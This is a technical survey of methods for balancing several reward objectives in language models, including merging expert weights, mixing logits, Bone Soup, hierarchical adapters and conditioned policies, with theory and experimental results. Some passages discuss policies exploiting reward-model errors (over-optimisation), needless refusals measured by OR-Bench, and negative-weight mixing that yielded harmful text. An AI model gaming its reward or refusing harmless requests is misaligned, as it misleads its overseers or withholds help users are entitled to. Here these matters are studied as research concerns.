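This is a weighted average of the experts, so merging can reach the optimum at every weighting. But the coefficients are proportional to $w_i\eta_i$. If harmlessness has three times the curvature of helpfulness, a user who weights the two equally needs a merge of 25% helpful expert and 75% harmless expert, and a 50/50 merge gives the wrong policy.

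The model also assumes that each expert is at a maximum of its training objective. Average reward alone has no maximum for a softmax policy, since raising the logit of the best answer always increases the reward slightly. Adding a KL penalty creates a maximum, because the optimum is then a definite distribution with every probability above zero.

### When the curvatures differ

In a real network, one objective may be sensitive to some parameters and another objective to others. Suppose there are two parameters $x$ and $y$, with the helpful expert at (0, 0) and the harmless expert at (1, 1). (The numbers are invented to fit the analysis.) Helpfulness is twice as sensitive to $x$ as to $y$, and harmlessness the reverse:

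$$J_{\text{helpful}} = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}x^2 - \tfrac{1}{3}y^2, \qquad J_{\text{harmless}} = 1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(1-x)^2 - \tfrac{2}{3}(1-y)^2.$$

Each expert scores 1 on its own objective and 0 on the other. The equal merge, at (0.5, 0.5), scores 0.75 on both. The best policy for equal shares, at (1/3, 2/3), scores 0.778 on both. It is closer to the helpful expert in the parameter that matters more for helpfulness and closer to the harmless expert in the other. No merge can reach this policy, because a merge applies the same coefficient to every parameter.

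Rame and colleagues bound this loss for two objectives, assuming that the curvatures act on each parameter separately. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the two objectives' curvatures at any parameter (in this section $M$ no longer counts objectives). Let $\Delta$ be each expert's advantage over the other on its own objective, taken to be equal for both. At shares $w$ and $1-w$, the best merge falls short of the optimum by at most

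$$\frac{w^2(1-w)^2(M-1)^2}{w(1-w)(M-1)^2 + M}\,\Delta.$$

At equal shares this simplifies to $\frac{1}{4}\big(\frac{M-1}{M+1}\big)^2\Delta$. With an advantage of 1, the merge scores 0.75 whatever $M$ is, and the bound limits how much better the true optimum could be:

| Curvature ratio $M$ | Coin toss between experts | Best merge | Highest possible optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
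| 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.778 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.917 |

The two-parameter example reaches the bound exactly for $M = 2$, and changing its curvatures to 10/11 and 1/11 reaches it for $M = 10$. Measured from the coin toss, merging achieves 90% of the possible improvement for $M = 2$ and 60% for $M = 10$. In a network with billions of parameters, the bound can be much too pessimistic because $M is the worst ratio across all parameters, including those where the experts barely differ. Rame and colleagues point out that a separate coefficient for each parameter could remove the loss, but this requires estimating the curvatures, which is hard for networks of this size.

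They also use the bound to explain why merging does worse when rewards are opposed. More diverse rewards should have more different curvatures, which raises $M$ and loosens the guarantee. This is plausible but incomplete, because two opposed rewards can have identical curvature, and merging is then optimal in the quadratic model however strongly they conflict. Their other explanation doesn't assume that the curvatures differ. Opposed rewards drive the experts further apart, where the quadratic approximation and linear mode connectivity may both fail.

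### Choosing coefficients and choosing experts

*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which merging misses the optimum. The two rewards are $-(x-1)^2-(y-1)^2$ and $-(x-3)^2-4(y+1)^2$, so the experts are at their maxima, (1, 1) and (3, −1). When the rewards are weighted equally, the optimum is (2, −0.6), but averaging the experts equally gives (2, 0). The average of the two rewards is −2.6 at the optimum and −3.5 at the merged point.

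Most of that loss comes from using the user's shares as coefficients. Giving the second expert a coefficient of 5/7 raises the score to about −2.86, which recovers roughly 70% of the loss. A developer can find such a coefficient by scoring several merges on a validation set, but merging is convenient partly because it avoids a search for every user.

Xie and colleagues change the experts instead. They train one on a 60/40 mixture of the rewards and the other on 40/60. Averaging these two equally gives about (2, −0.58), which is almost exactly right, but averaging now covers a narrower range of preferences. For a user who wants only the first reward, the closest it can get is the 60/40 expert, which scores −2.76 on that reward where 0 is possible. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) shows that, for rewards of equal curvature, interpolation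 is optimal within the range the experts span, and that the loss beyond it grows with the square of the distance to the edge of the range. With experts at 60/40 and 40/60, a user at 100/0 therefore loses four times as much as a user at 80/20.

### A network in which no average is right

The quadratic model does not settle whether merging is optimal for language models trained in the usual way, with a KL penalty. In *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024) prove that, under this penalty and many related ones, there are rewards, a network and a weighting for which no average of the experts' parameters gives the best policy.

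Their counterexample has one prompt, three possible answers and three objectives. Each objective gives a reward of 1 to a different answer and 0 to the other two. The reference policy is uniform and $\beta$ is 1. The network has two layers whose parameters are multiplied together. Each expert has a 1 in both layers for the answer its objective rewards, so that answer has a logit of 1. Averaging the experts with weights $\lambda_i$ puts $\lambda_i$ in both layers for answer $i$, so the logits are $\lambda_1^2$, $\lambda_2^2$ and $\lambda_3^2$.

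When the shares are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the optimal logits are also 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any constant added to all three. For the squares of the coefficients to have that spacing, the coefficients must be at least 0, 0.577 and 0.816. These minimums add up to 1.39, but the coefficients must add up to 1, so no merge is optimal.

The theorem shows that merging can fail, but the failure in this example is small. If the coefficients equal the shares, the merged policy gives the three answers with probabilities 0.272, 0.304 and 0.424, while the optimal policy gives them with probabilities 0.230, 0.321 and 0.448. The merged policy's penalised reward is 0.365, compared with 0.370 for the optimal policy and 0.333 for the reference policy, so it achieves about 87% of the possible gain over the reference policy.

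Shi and colleagues also describe a way to make merging fail badly. An attention layer, the part of a language model that determines which earlier tokens it draws on, multiplies a matrix of queries by a matrix of keys. Flipping the sign of every entry in both matrices leaves their product unchanged, so the model behaves exactly as before. But if one expert has flipped matrices and the other has nearly the same matrices unflipped, an equal merge cancels them to almost nothing, and the layer attends to all tokens about equally. A 70/30 merge shrinks the product to 16% of its size. When Shi and colleagues flipped the last two layers of one of two T5 models, the merged policies became noticeably worse, while logit mixing was unaffected.

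Fine-tuning from a shared start is very unlikely to flip a whole matrix, so this case doesn't predict what happens in practice. But it shows that the quality of a merge depends on how the experts' weights encode their behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself, so no guarantee can be based only on the rewards and the policies.

### Multiplying probabilities instead

Logit mixing avoids the problem because it works with the experts' predictions. Its justification starts from the KL-penalised optimum of the previous section, which for reward $r_i$ is

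$$\pi_i(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r_i(y)/\beta}}{Z_i}.$$

Raise each expert's probability to the power of its share and multiply the results:

$$\prod_i \pi_i(y)^{w_i} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{\sum_i w_i}\; e^{\sum_i w_i r_i(y)/\beta}}{\prod_i Z_i^{w_i}}.$$

The shares add to one, so the reference probability appears to the first power. The exponent contains the scalarised reward $r_w$, and the denominator is the same for every answer, so normalising cancels it. The result is exactly the optimal policy for training on $r_w$. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum, so adding the experts' weighted logits implements it.

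We can check this with the three answers from the previous section. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a uniform reference, the helpful expert gives the full answer, the refusal and the partial answer with probabilities 0.696, 0.094 and 0.210. For the harmless expert, the probabilities are 0.094, 0.696 and 0.210. At equal shares, the products are $\sqrt{0.696 \times 0.094} = 0.256$ for the full answer, 0.256 for the refusal and 0.210 for the partial answer. Dividing by their sum gives 0.355, 0.355 and 0.290, the same probabilities as training directly on the equally weighted reward. A coin toss between the experts would give the partial answer only 21% of the time, whereas multiplication favours answers that are not unlikely under either expert.

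Merging parameters gives the same result whenever the logits are a linear function of the parameters that differ between experts. Shi and colleagues note that this holds if training changes only a final linear layer. In deeper layers the parameters multiply one another, as in the counterexample, so the equivalence no longer holds.

### What the experts must have in common

The derivation holds only if every expert has the same reference policy and the same $\beta$. If one developer trains the helpful expert with $\beta = 0.1$ and another trains the harmless expert with $\beta = 0.2$, a 50/50 mix effectively weights helpfulness and harmlessness 67/33.

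Merging also gives the right policy only if the experts were trained with a KL penalty. Shi and colleagues give an example with four answers. The first scores 1 on one objective and −1 on the other, the second has these scores reversed, the third scores 0.5 on both, and the fourth scores 0 on both. Without a penalty, an expert trained to the optimum on the first objective always gives the first answer, and one trained on the second always gives the second. When the objectives are weighted equally, the best policy gives the third answer, but the experts never give the third or the fourth, so no method that combines only the finished policies can tell which of those is better. A KL penalty prevents this loss because it leaves every answer with a probability that reflects its reward. Runs without the penalty usually stop well short of the optimum, so in practice some of the information survives.

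Trained experts are never exactly optimal for their intended rewards. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) handles this by deriving each expert's reward from its policy. Any trained policy $\pi_i$ is the exact optimum for the reward $\beta \log(\pi_i/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so multiplying the experts gives the exact optimum for the weighted sum of the rewards they actually learned. If that sum is within $\varepsilon$ of the intended reward on every answer, apart from a constant for each prompt, the loss is at most $\varepsilon^2/(2\beta)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the bound is 0.025 points of reward.

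This condition is hard to meet because it must hold on every answer. Hamidieh and colleagues warn about rare answers that exploit a flaw in the reward. A developer who compares the learned and intended rewards on sampled answers may never see such an answer, yet it can account for most of the difference between the mix and the policy that training would produce.

### One token at a time

The product rule applies to whole answers, and computing it exactly would require summing over every possible text. Logit mixing instead applies the rule to each next token, which gives a different distribution.

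Suppose a helpful expert and a harmless expert each open with "Sure" half the time and "It depends" half the time. After "It depends", both give the same cautious answer. After "Sure", the helpful expert gives full instructions 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, and the harmless expert does the reverse. With the experts weighted equally, the product of their probabilities for each whole answer is $\sqrt{0.495 \times 0.005} \approx 0.05$ for "Sure" with instructions, the same for "Sure" with a refusal, and 0.5 for the cautious answer. After normalising, 83% of answers are cautious.

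The experts assign the same probabilities to the opening, so mixing them token by token produces "Sure" half the time, followed by instructions or a refusal at even odds. Half of the mix's answers are therefore extreme, compared with a sixth under the optimal policy. The correct rule would make "Sure" five times less likely because the experts diverge after it, but the next-token probabilities contain no information about that divergence. The two rules give the same result only if the experts overlap equally after every opening. Shi and colleagues list this as a limitation of their method, and parameter merging shares it to the extent that it approximates logit mixing.

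Hamidieh and colleagues tested how well the token-level rule predicts the result of real training. Using a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters, they trained experts for helpfulness and harmlessness, and a policy for each of three weightings. They measured the KL divergence from each trained policy to the corresponding mix of the experts. The median was 0.58 times the divergence from the trained policy to the reference model. A perfect prediction would give 0 and the reference model itself gives 1, so the mix was typically closer to the trained policy than the reference model was, but still far from it.

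With 20 simple rewards, such as readability and formality, the figure was 0.24 for experts trained by reinforcement learning. It was 1.05 for experts trained on fixed pairs of answers, although those mixes came close to the target reward. These training methods do not use the scale of the reward, and the experts' changes partly cancel when averaged, so Hamidieh and colleagues had to strengthen the mixes. The figures include both the token-level error and the effects of imperfect training.

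### Experts trained by reinforcement learning

Most theory about merging comes from supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough is as good as a feast*, examine whether merging works differently after reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.1-8B separately on mathematics, programming, instruction following, logic puzzles and ranking, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning, and merged the resulting experts in pairs. TIES, the merging method in the last column, prunes the experts' weight changes and reconciles their signs before combining them.

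| Training | Size of parameter change (maths / code / instructions) | Average loss, plain averaging | Average loss, TIES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 6.50 / 7.75 / 4.83 | 22% | 19% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.78 / 0.71 / 0.64 | 17% | 7.1% |

Reinforcement learning changes the parameters far less than supervised training does. If the changes for mathematics and programming are roughly at right angles, the squared distance between those two experts and the leading error in treating a merge as an average of outputs are both about ninety times smaller. Yet plain averaging, the method used in rewarded soups, benefits only modestly, and the puzzle experts still lost 56% of their score.

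Ren and colleagues argue that the changes are small partly because reinforcement learning, unlike supervised training, multiplies each update by the answer's advantage, which is its reward minus a baseline. The average size of the advantage can't exceed the standard deviation of the rewards. Once a model solves a problem almost every time, its rewards barely vary, so further training on that problem barely changes the parameters.

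This argument fits problems with a right answer better than it fits preferences. Under a KL penalty, a policy keeps giving varied answers with different scores. In the three-answer example, the helpful expert's scores still have a standard deviation of 0.35 at its optimum. Ren and colleagues also merged different skills, aiming to keep both. A merge that balances helpfulness against harmlessness is supposed to give up some of each, so a loss relative to the expert doesn't by itself contradict linear mode connectivity.

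*Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026) identifies a different problem. Reinforcement learning changes only a sparse set of parameters, which differs from expert to expert. When only one of two experts has changed a parameter, merging them equally halves the change and weakens that expert's skill. The paper proposes separating shared changes from unique ones and rescaling them.

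Whether this helps with a preference trade-off depends on why the other expert did not change the parameter. If its objective is insensitive to that parameter, the best policy for any weighting keeps the whole change, and averaging only loses reward. This is the quadratic analysis with a very large $M$. But if the shared starting model already had the best value for the other objective, the two objectives conflict there, and a partial change is the right compromise. The experts' parameters look the same in both cases, so a developer has to measure the rewards to find out which case applies.

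## Experiments: merged experts against one training run per weighting

The amount of reward lost by merging depends on curvatures and distances that nobody has measured for a large network, so researchers have trained policies both ways and compared the results.

In most of the experiments, researchers take one base model, train an expert for each reward model, and merge the experts at eleven evenly spaced weightings. They also use the same base model and reward models to train policies on the scalarised reward for some or all of those weightings. Each policy answers held-out prompts, the reward models score the answers, and the policy's average scores are plotted as one point. The researchers then compare the two sets of points by eye and by hypervolume.

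Training one policy per weighting only approximates the true Pareto front, so a merged policy can score higher than this benchmark. When it does, the benchmark runs may have stopped short of the optimum. The plots show reward without the KL penalty, so the merged policy may also have scored higher by moving further from the reference policy.

### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues ran the first such test in 2023. They trained LLaMA-7B to summarise Reuters news, using one reward model that favours complete summaries and another that favours factual ones. The area over the front (lower is better) was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for training a separate model for each weighting, so merging did about 8% worse. On Reddit posts the figures were 1.176 and 1.186, so merging did better by less than 1%. The outputs were only 16 to 32 tokens long, roughly a sentence.

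These were the only two text tasks with a full sweep of weightings. For Stack Exchange questions, film reviews and a chat assistant, the merged experts were compared with a single training run that weighted the rewards equally. The reward models in these tasks differed in architecture and training, but they all judged whether an answer was adequate, so there was probably little conflict between them to test.

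The image captioning experiments are more informative about conflict between rewards, because the rewards are formulas that compare a caption with ones people wrote. BLEU1 measures how many of the generated words appear in the human captions, and ROUGE measures how much of the human captions the model recovers. With these two rewards, merging and per-weighting training tied at 0.140. Merging did clearly better when BLEU4, which matches four-word sequences, replaced BLEU1. Per-weighting training did better when BLEU1 was paired with METEOR, which allows for synonyms. Training on METEOR alone had made the other scores worse.

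Image generation gave a similar contrast. With two reward models for visual appeal, merging produced a better front than per-weighting training. Merges that gave the second expert a weight of 10% or 20% even beat the first expert on its own reward. The quadratic analysis assumes that the first expert is already at the maximum of its reward, which would make this impossible. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also smooths out noise from individual training runs. They then added a third reward from a detector that scores whether images are safe for work. The detector flags poor images less often, so it partly rewards bad pictures. With all three rewards, per-weighting training scored higher than merging.

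In a test with a simulated running humanoid, one reward was speed and the other was speed minus a penalty for forceful movements. A policy trained on the average of the two rewards slightly outperformed the merged policies.

Rame and colleagues averaged the reward over users with random weightings. On this measure, training a separate policy for each weighting took many more than two runs to match merges of two experts. They also found that adding a third policy to the merge, trained on equal shares of BLEU1 and ROUGE, improved the merged front, so merging the two original experts had not covered everything that the training procedure could reach.

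### Logit mixing

In 2024, Shi and colleagues compared logit mixing with parameter merging and per-weighting training, using Llama 2 7B. On Reddit summaries, the Pareto front from logit mixing was generally above the other two. For a chat assistant with rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, logit mixing beat parameter merging on every pair of rewards, but per-weighting training did better than logit mixing on harmlessness and humour. With all three rewards weighted equally, the overall reward from logit mixing was 12.8% higher than from parameter merging. This percentage is hard to interpret because the zero point of a reward model is arbitrary.

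Mixing predictions can also combine models of different sizes, which parameter merging can't. Shi and colleagues mixed a 7-billion-parameter coding model with two 13-billion-parameter chat models. With 75% of the weight on the coding model, the mix scored 45.1 on a coding test, against 41.7 for the coding model alone, and it also scored higher than the coding model on mathematics and reasoning. With equal weights, the mix scored higher on reasoning than any of the three models, but its coding score fell to 22.0, below all three.

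The experiments also included weights outside the usual range. With a weight of 5 on a helpful expert and −4 on a safe one, logit mixing still produced coherent and harmful text, while the merged network repeated the word "Start".

### Bone Soup: experts trained on mixed rewards

Bone Soup, the method of Xie and colleagues, trains its experts on mixtures of the rewards, like the 60/40 and 40/60 experts in the earlier example. With $n$ objectives, expert $i$ trains on

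$$h_i = b\,r_i + c\sum_{j \ne i} r_j, \qquad c = \frac{1-b}{n-1},$$

where $b$ is the share of the expert's main objective. Rewarded soups is the case $b = 1$. To choose $b$, Xie and colleagues train experts with $b$ at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 for a fifth of the full number of steps, and keep the value with the best hypervolume.

The user's shares no longer work as merging coefficients, because an equal merge of a 60/40 expert and a 40/60 expert already contains both rewards twice over. Instead, the method looks for coefficients $\lambda_i$ that make the weighted sum of the experts' rewards equal to the reward the user wants, $\sum_i \lambda_i h_i = \sum_i w_i r_i$. The solution is

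$$\lambda_i = \frac{w_i - c}{b - c}.$$

For two objectives and $b = 0.6$, this gives:

| User's shares | 50/50 | 60/40 | 70/30 | 100/0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging coefficients | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 | 1.5 and −0.5 | 3 and −2 |

At 60/40 the user gets the first expert. Beyond 60/40, one coefficient is negative and the merge extrapolates past the expert. The merge extrapolates at eight of the eleven usual weightings and is a true average only at 40/60, 50/50 and 60/40.

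In the earlier example with two quadratic rewards, the best score that averaging could give a user at 100/0 on the first reward was −2.76. The coefficients 3 and −2 raise that to about −0.87, and the best possible score is 0. These coefficients are less extreme than they look, because experts with similar rewards lie close together. If the rewards curve equally, this combination gives exactly the expert that rewarded soups would have trained. By contrast, the weights of 5 and −4 that broke the merged network in the test by Shi and colleagues went far beyond experts that were already specialised.

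In a last step, Xie and colleagues enlarge the merged policy's total change from the starting model by 10% to 50%, choosing the amount on validation data. If merging parameters approximates mixing logits, enlarging the change by 50% works like dividing the KL coefficient by 1.5. The policy gains reward partly by moving further from the reference model, and a rewarded soup could do the same.

They tested the method on answering questions from given texts, using T5-large, a model with under a billion parameters, and on assistant and summary tasks with Llama 2 7B. Higher hypervolume is better here:

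| Rewards | Per-weighting | Rewarded soups | Logit mixing | Bone Soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality, relevance (T5) | 0.27 | 0.28 | | 0.35 |
| Completeness, relevance (T5) | 0.61 | 0.82 | | 0.86 |
| Factuality, completeness (T5) | 0.16 | 0.17 | | 0.20 |
| Helpfulness, harmlessness (Llama 2) | | 1.06 | 1.08 | 1.24 |
| Helpfulness, humour (Llama 2) | | 1.12 | 1.09 | 1.24 |
| Faithfulness, general preference (Llama 2) | | 0.61 | 0.62 | 1.12 |

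The comparison in the first column, where even plain merging appears to beat per-weighting training, isn't fair because the per-weighting fronts have only two or three points each and the merged fronts have nine to eleven. A sparse front dominates less area even if each of its policies is good. On the plots, Bone Soup came close to the per-weighting policies for factuality against relevance and outperformed them on the other two pairs. With all three rewards, per-weighting training dominated rewarded soups, and Bone Soup dominated per-weighting training.

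The last three rows have no per-weighting results, so they only compare ways of combining experts. In these rows, logit mixing does about as well as parameter merging, which casts doubt on the size of the advantage that Shi and colleagues found for logit mixing.

Bone Soup's advantage over rewarded soups seems to come partly from better experts. When Xie and colleagues trained T5 on factuality alone, the policy moved away from the reference so quickly that training had to stop early. Training on a mixture of rewards was steadier and ended with higher factuality, even though factuality had less weight in the reward. Using a mixture mattered more than its exact proportions. All eleven mixed-reward versions tested, including eight with random proportions, ranked above rewarded soups on all three pairs.

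The merging coefficients also matter. Merging the mixed-reward experts with the user's own shares as coefficients gave worse results than rewarded soups on the factuality and completeness pair, and only slightly better results on the other pairs.

### Hierarchical experts

Bone Soup produces better models to merge, but its training stage is more complicated. *Multi-objective Large Language Model Alignment with Hierarchical Experts* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2025) starts from finished single-objective models and builds the intermediate experts without training. It subtracts the base model's parameters from each single-objective model's and compresses the difference into an adapter, a small set of added parameters. For a balance such as 50/50, it combines the differences with a method that strengthens changes useful to every objective and suppresses conflicting ones, then compresses the result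 into another adapter.

The method then trains routers, very small networks that set how much each adapter contributes in each layer, based on the text being processed. It trains each router for one weighting by reinforcement learning, with a smoothed version of Chebyshev scalarisation. When a user enters a weighting, the system finds the nearest weightings that have experts and blends those experts. Two objectives require three adapters and one router.

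This is a hybrid of the two approaches, because it still trains for each weighting but updates only the router, a tiny part of the network. For three objectives on Llama 2 7B, the trained part has 8 million parameters.

In seven comparisons with two objectives each, the method's front dominated those of rewarded soups and logit mixing and came close to that of per-weighting training. Li and colleagues call per-weighting training a theoretical upper bound, but they ran it for only a few main weightings because of the compute required, so the comparison doesn't cover the weightings in between.

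They also removed parts of the system to see what each contributes. Adding one merged adapter to the two single-objective adapters extended the front a great deal near the merged adapter's own weighting but left gaps elsewhere. Adding only a router gave a modest gain, and adding both made the front almost complete. Everything in the merged adapter came from the two single-objective adapters, so plain averaging must have wasted some of what they had learned. This fits the theory that using the same coefficient for every parameter is too crude.

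Li and colleagues also tested five objectives: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. In one test, complexity and verbosity each had a third of the weight, and the other three shared the rest. The table in their paper ranks methods by the plain average of the five scores, which ignores that weighting. Applying it gives the second column:

| Method | Plain average | Average with the user's weighting |
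|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical experts | 62.1 | 55.1 |
| Logit mixing | 60.5 | 53.8 |
| Conditioned policy | 59.6 | 54.0 |
| Rewarded soups | 58.9 | 51.6 |

Hierarchical experts still rank first and rewarded soups last. The conditioned policy moves ahead of logit mixing because it had lost correctness by following this user's request. The test covered three of the 1,001 weightings in a five-objective grid with steps of ten percentage points.

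### Merging during training

Per-weighting training and rewarded soups are two ends of one scale. Ghari, Sciabola and Wang (2025), in *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards*, train each expert for $m$ steps, merge the experts, restart every expert from the merged model, and repeat. If $m$ equals the length of the whole run, they merge only once, at the end, as in rewarded soups.

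Now suppose $m = 1$. All experts start from the same parameters $\theta$, and expert $i$ takes one step of size $\eta$ in the direction $g_i$ that improves its own objective. Merging them by the user's shares gives

$$\sum_i w_i(\theta + \eta g_i) = \theta + \eta \sum_i w_i g_i,$$

which is the same as one step on the scalarised reward. (This is exact for plain gradient steps. Practical optimisers rescale each step, so the match becomes approximate.) The experts can drift apart only between merges, and $m$ controls how far.

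Ghari and colleagues tested intermediate values on three tasks, each with three rewards and equal shares. The columns on the right hold average scores, where higher is better:

| Task | Steps between merges | Per-weighting | Rewarded soups | Iterative merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing small molecules | 4 of 100 | 1.291 | 1.306 | 1.402 |
| Designing DNA sequences | 8 of 200 | 0.567 | 0.567 | 0.593 |
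| Summarising Reddit posts | 40 of 160 | 0.453 | 0.473 | 0.485 |

Iterative merging came first each time, and the two ends of the scale were close together on the first two tasks. The molecule and DNA scores are averages over the best of 10,000 generated candidates, meaning those that no other candidate from the same model dominated. This measure suits a chemist looking for a few good molecules, but it is less suited to a chatbot, whose users get its ordinary answers. For the summaries, Ghari and colleagues tried seven sets of merging coefficients and kept the one with the highest average reward. There was no such selection for per-weighting training, which may explain part of the gap.

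The convergence analysis, which assumes convex losses, contains an error term that grows with $(m-1)^2$, which favours frequent merging. Another term can shrink as $m$ grows, and the best value of $m$ has to be found by trial and error.

The method uses the weighting at every merge, so the developer has to choose the weighting before training starts, and serving eleven weightings would take eleven runs. It may be a better way to train for one weighting, but it gives up the main advantage of merging, which is a serious drawback when the goal is to offer users a choice.

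### Merging models or mixing data

Many developers combine objectives by mixing training examples for each into one dataset. This resembles training on a scalarised reward with a fixed weighting, except that the proportions of the data set the weights. Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared data mixing with merging for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on ten preference datasets with direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of answers without a separate reward model. For merging, they trained five experts on different parts of the data. For mixing, they trained one policy on a mixture and tried three ways of selecting that mixture.

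They scored the results on public benchmarks, so in this case no method could profit from flaws in a reward model it had trained against. The figures are average percentage gains over the starting model across the three qualities:

| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Simplest data mixture | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Best data mixture | 10.2 | 1.5 |
| Rewarded soups | 9.6 | −0.2 |
| Best earlier merging method | 13.0 | 2.5 |
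| Their own merging method | 15.0 | 3.4 |

Yang and colleagues' conclusion that merging is superior holds only for the best merging methods. They compared thirteen merging methods with three mixtures. On each base model, four of the thirteen beat the best mixture, but only two did so on both. Those two break each layer's parameter changes into separate directions and reduce the overlap between experts before adding the changes together. Rewarded soups scored below the best mixture on both models. On Llama 3, a single expert trained on the data for both helpfulness and harmlessness scored 9.7, slightly more than the soup that included it.

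Most of the gain on Llama 3 comes from one benchmark, OR-Bench, which tests whether a model refuses harmless requests that look dangerous. The starting model scored 27 out of 100, the best mixture 50, and the new merging method 69. On SaladBench, which tests safety directly, the merged model scored 89.9, below both the starting model's 91.2 and the mixture's 92.1. Yang and colleagues average the two benchmarks into a single harmlessness score, so most of the measured gain in harmlessness comes from fewer needless refusals. Users may well welcome that, but a developer who cared mainly about dangerous requests would choose the mixture.

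### Which rewards merge well

Rame and colleagues conclude from their captioning and image experiments that merging does better relative to per-weighting training when the rewards are more similar. This agrees with the theory, in which opposed rewards make the experts diverge. Later results fit the rule less well. Shi and colleagues found that logit mixing did worse than per-weighting training on harmlessness and humour, rather than on helpfulness and harmlessness, the standard example of conflicting rewards.

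The results of Li and colleagues for Llama 3.1 8B show a much worse failure on helpfulness and harmlessness. They used prompts from a dataset on which none of the models had trained:

| Objectives with weight | Starting model | Rewarded soups | Logit mixing | Hierarchical experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 2.36 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.55 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 1.50 |
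| Helpfulness and harmlessness | 0.63 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Harmlessness and humour | −0.04 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 1.58 |

With all the weight on helpfulness, each of these methods should return the helpful expert. The difference between 0.76 and 2.36 must therefore come from the experts or the test conditions, not from how the methods combine experts, so the columns are a poor guide to which method is best.

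In the last column, the experts improved greatly on helpfulness and on harmlessness, but the blend of the two scored hardly better than the starting model. Blending harmlessness with humour kept nearly all of the gain. The experts in the rewarded soups column had improved so little that merging could not erase much gain. Mild training can make merging look safe because it leaves the experts close together, but the same merge may fail once a developer trains them harder.

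Developers would like to know whether two rewards are compatible before training on them. Rame and colleagues judged this by training on each reward and checking what happened to the others, which takes most of the work that merging requires. The results for harmlessness and humour show that developers can't reliably judge compatibility by whether two objectives sound opposed.

### Higher scores from the same reward models

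Apart from the benchmark tests, these experiments mostly score policies with the same reward models used to train them. The helpfulness and harmlessness models that Li and colleagues used agree with annotators on slightly under 80% of comparisons. A policy can raise its score by giving answers that people prefer or by exploiting the reward models' errors, and a Pareto front drawn from those scores doesn't show which happened.

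Comparing fronts at equal distance from the reference policy would help, because over-optimised policies tend to be far from it. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that higher rewards alone do not fully justify a method. They could not measure the distance directly for logit mixing, so they printed sample answers instead. Over-optimisation is a greater concern for Bone Soup, whose last step deliberately increases the distance. Xie and colleagues and Li and colleagues also used GPT-4 as a judge, and it mostly agreed with the reward models. However, Xie and colleagues list the lack of human evaluation as a limitation.

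The language models are also small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and none is newer than 2024. Larger models might merge better if training changes their parameters less, or worse if developers train them for longer on more demanding rewards. Nearly all the comparisons with per-weighting training involve two or three objectives, because the number of runs needed for a proper benchmark grows quickly with the number of objectives. The quality of merging is therefore hardest to check when there are many objectives, which is also when it would save the most training.

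## Experiments: one policy trained on many weightings

Merging gives users a policy that was never trained on the weighting they asked for, and training a separate policy for each weighting requires a new run every time. A conditioned policy, which takes the weighting as part of its input, in principle avoids both problems.

### Training on a weighting that keeps changing

In one training step, the developer draws a weighting at random, say 80% harmlessness and 20% helpfulness, and gives it to the policy together with a prompt. The policy answers, both reward models score the answer, and the update uses 0.8 times the harmlessness score plus 0.2 times the helpfulness score. The next sample might use 30/70. Over the whole run, training maximises

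$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p}\big[J_w(\pi(\cdot \mid w))\big],$$

where $p$ is the distribution that the weightings come from and $J_w$ is the average scalarised reward at weighting $w$.

The choice of $p$ matters a great deal in practice, because real networks share parameters between weightings and training runs stop early. If the network could represent the best policy for every weighting at once, the choice wouldn't matter as long as $p$ covered them all. The policy can behave differently for each weighting, so it would maximise the average by being optimal at each one.

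Training can also produce a policy that ignores the weighting. The average reward of such a policy is its scalarised reward at the average weighting, so with two objectives and a symmetric $p$, the developer has trained an ordinary 50/50 policy. Lee and colleagues show that the same KL penalty restrains this policy twice as strongly as it restrains an expert, because each objective counts for only half on average. When they reduced the penalty to compensate, the fronts improved, but those runs could also move further from the reference policy.

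### How the weighting enters

Multi-objective reinforcement learning had conditioned policies long before chatbots, and by 2024 researchers had adapted the idea to language models in several ways.

Rewards-in-Context (2024) puts target scores in the prompt. The developer scores a collection of answers, writes each answer's scores into its prompt, and fine-tunes the model to reproduce the answer. When a user enters a weighting, a formula converts it into target scores using the known range of each reward. The model learns mainly by imitation, although later rounds sample new answers and keep the good ones. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) found in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO* that the method's front spread out early and then stopped improving.

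Panacea (2024) feeds the weighting into the network through an adapter, which changes a layer by adding a matrix. This matrix combines separate directions, each multiplied by a number called a singular value. Panacea reserves one direction for each objective and uses the objective's weight to set the singular value. Conditional Language Policy (2024) keeps some parameters separate for each objective and averages them according to the sampled weighting. Rewarded soups does the same averaging, but only after training. Conditional Language Policy uses the averaged network to write answers during training, so the updates directly improve the averaged network.

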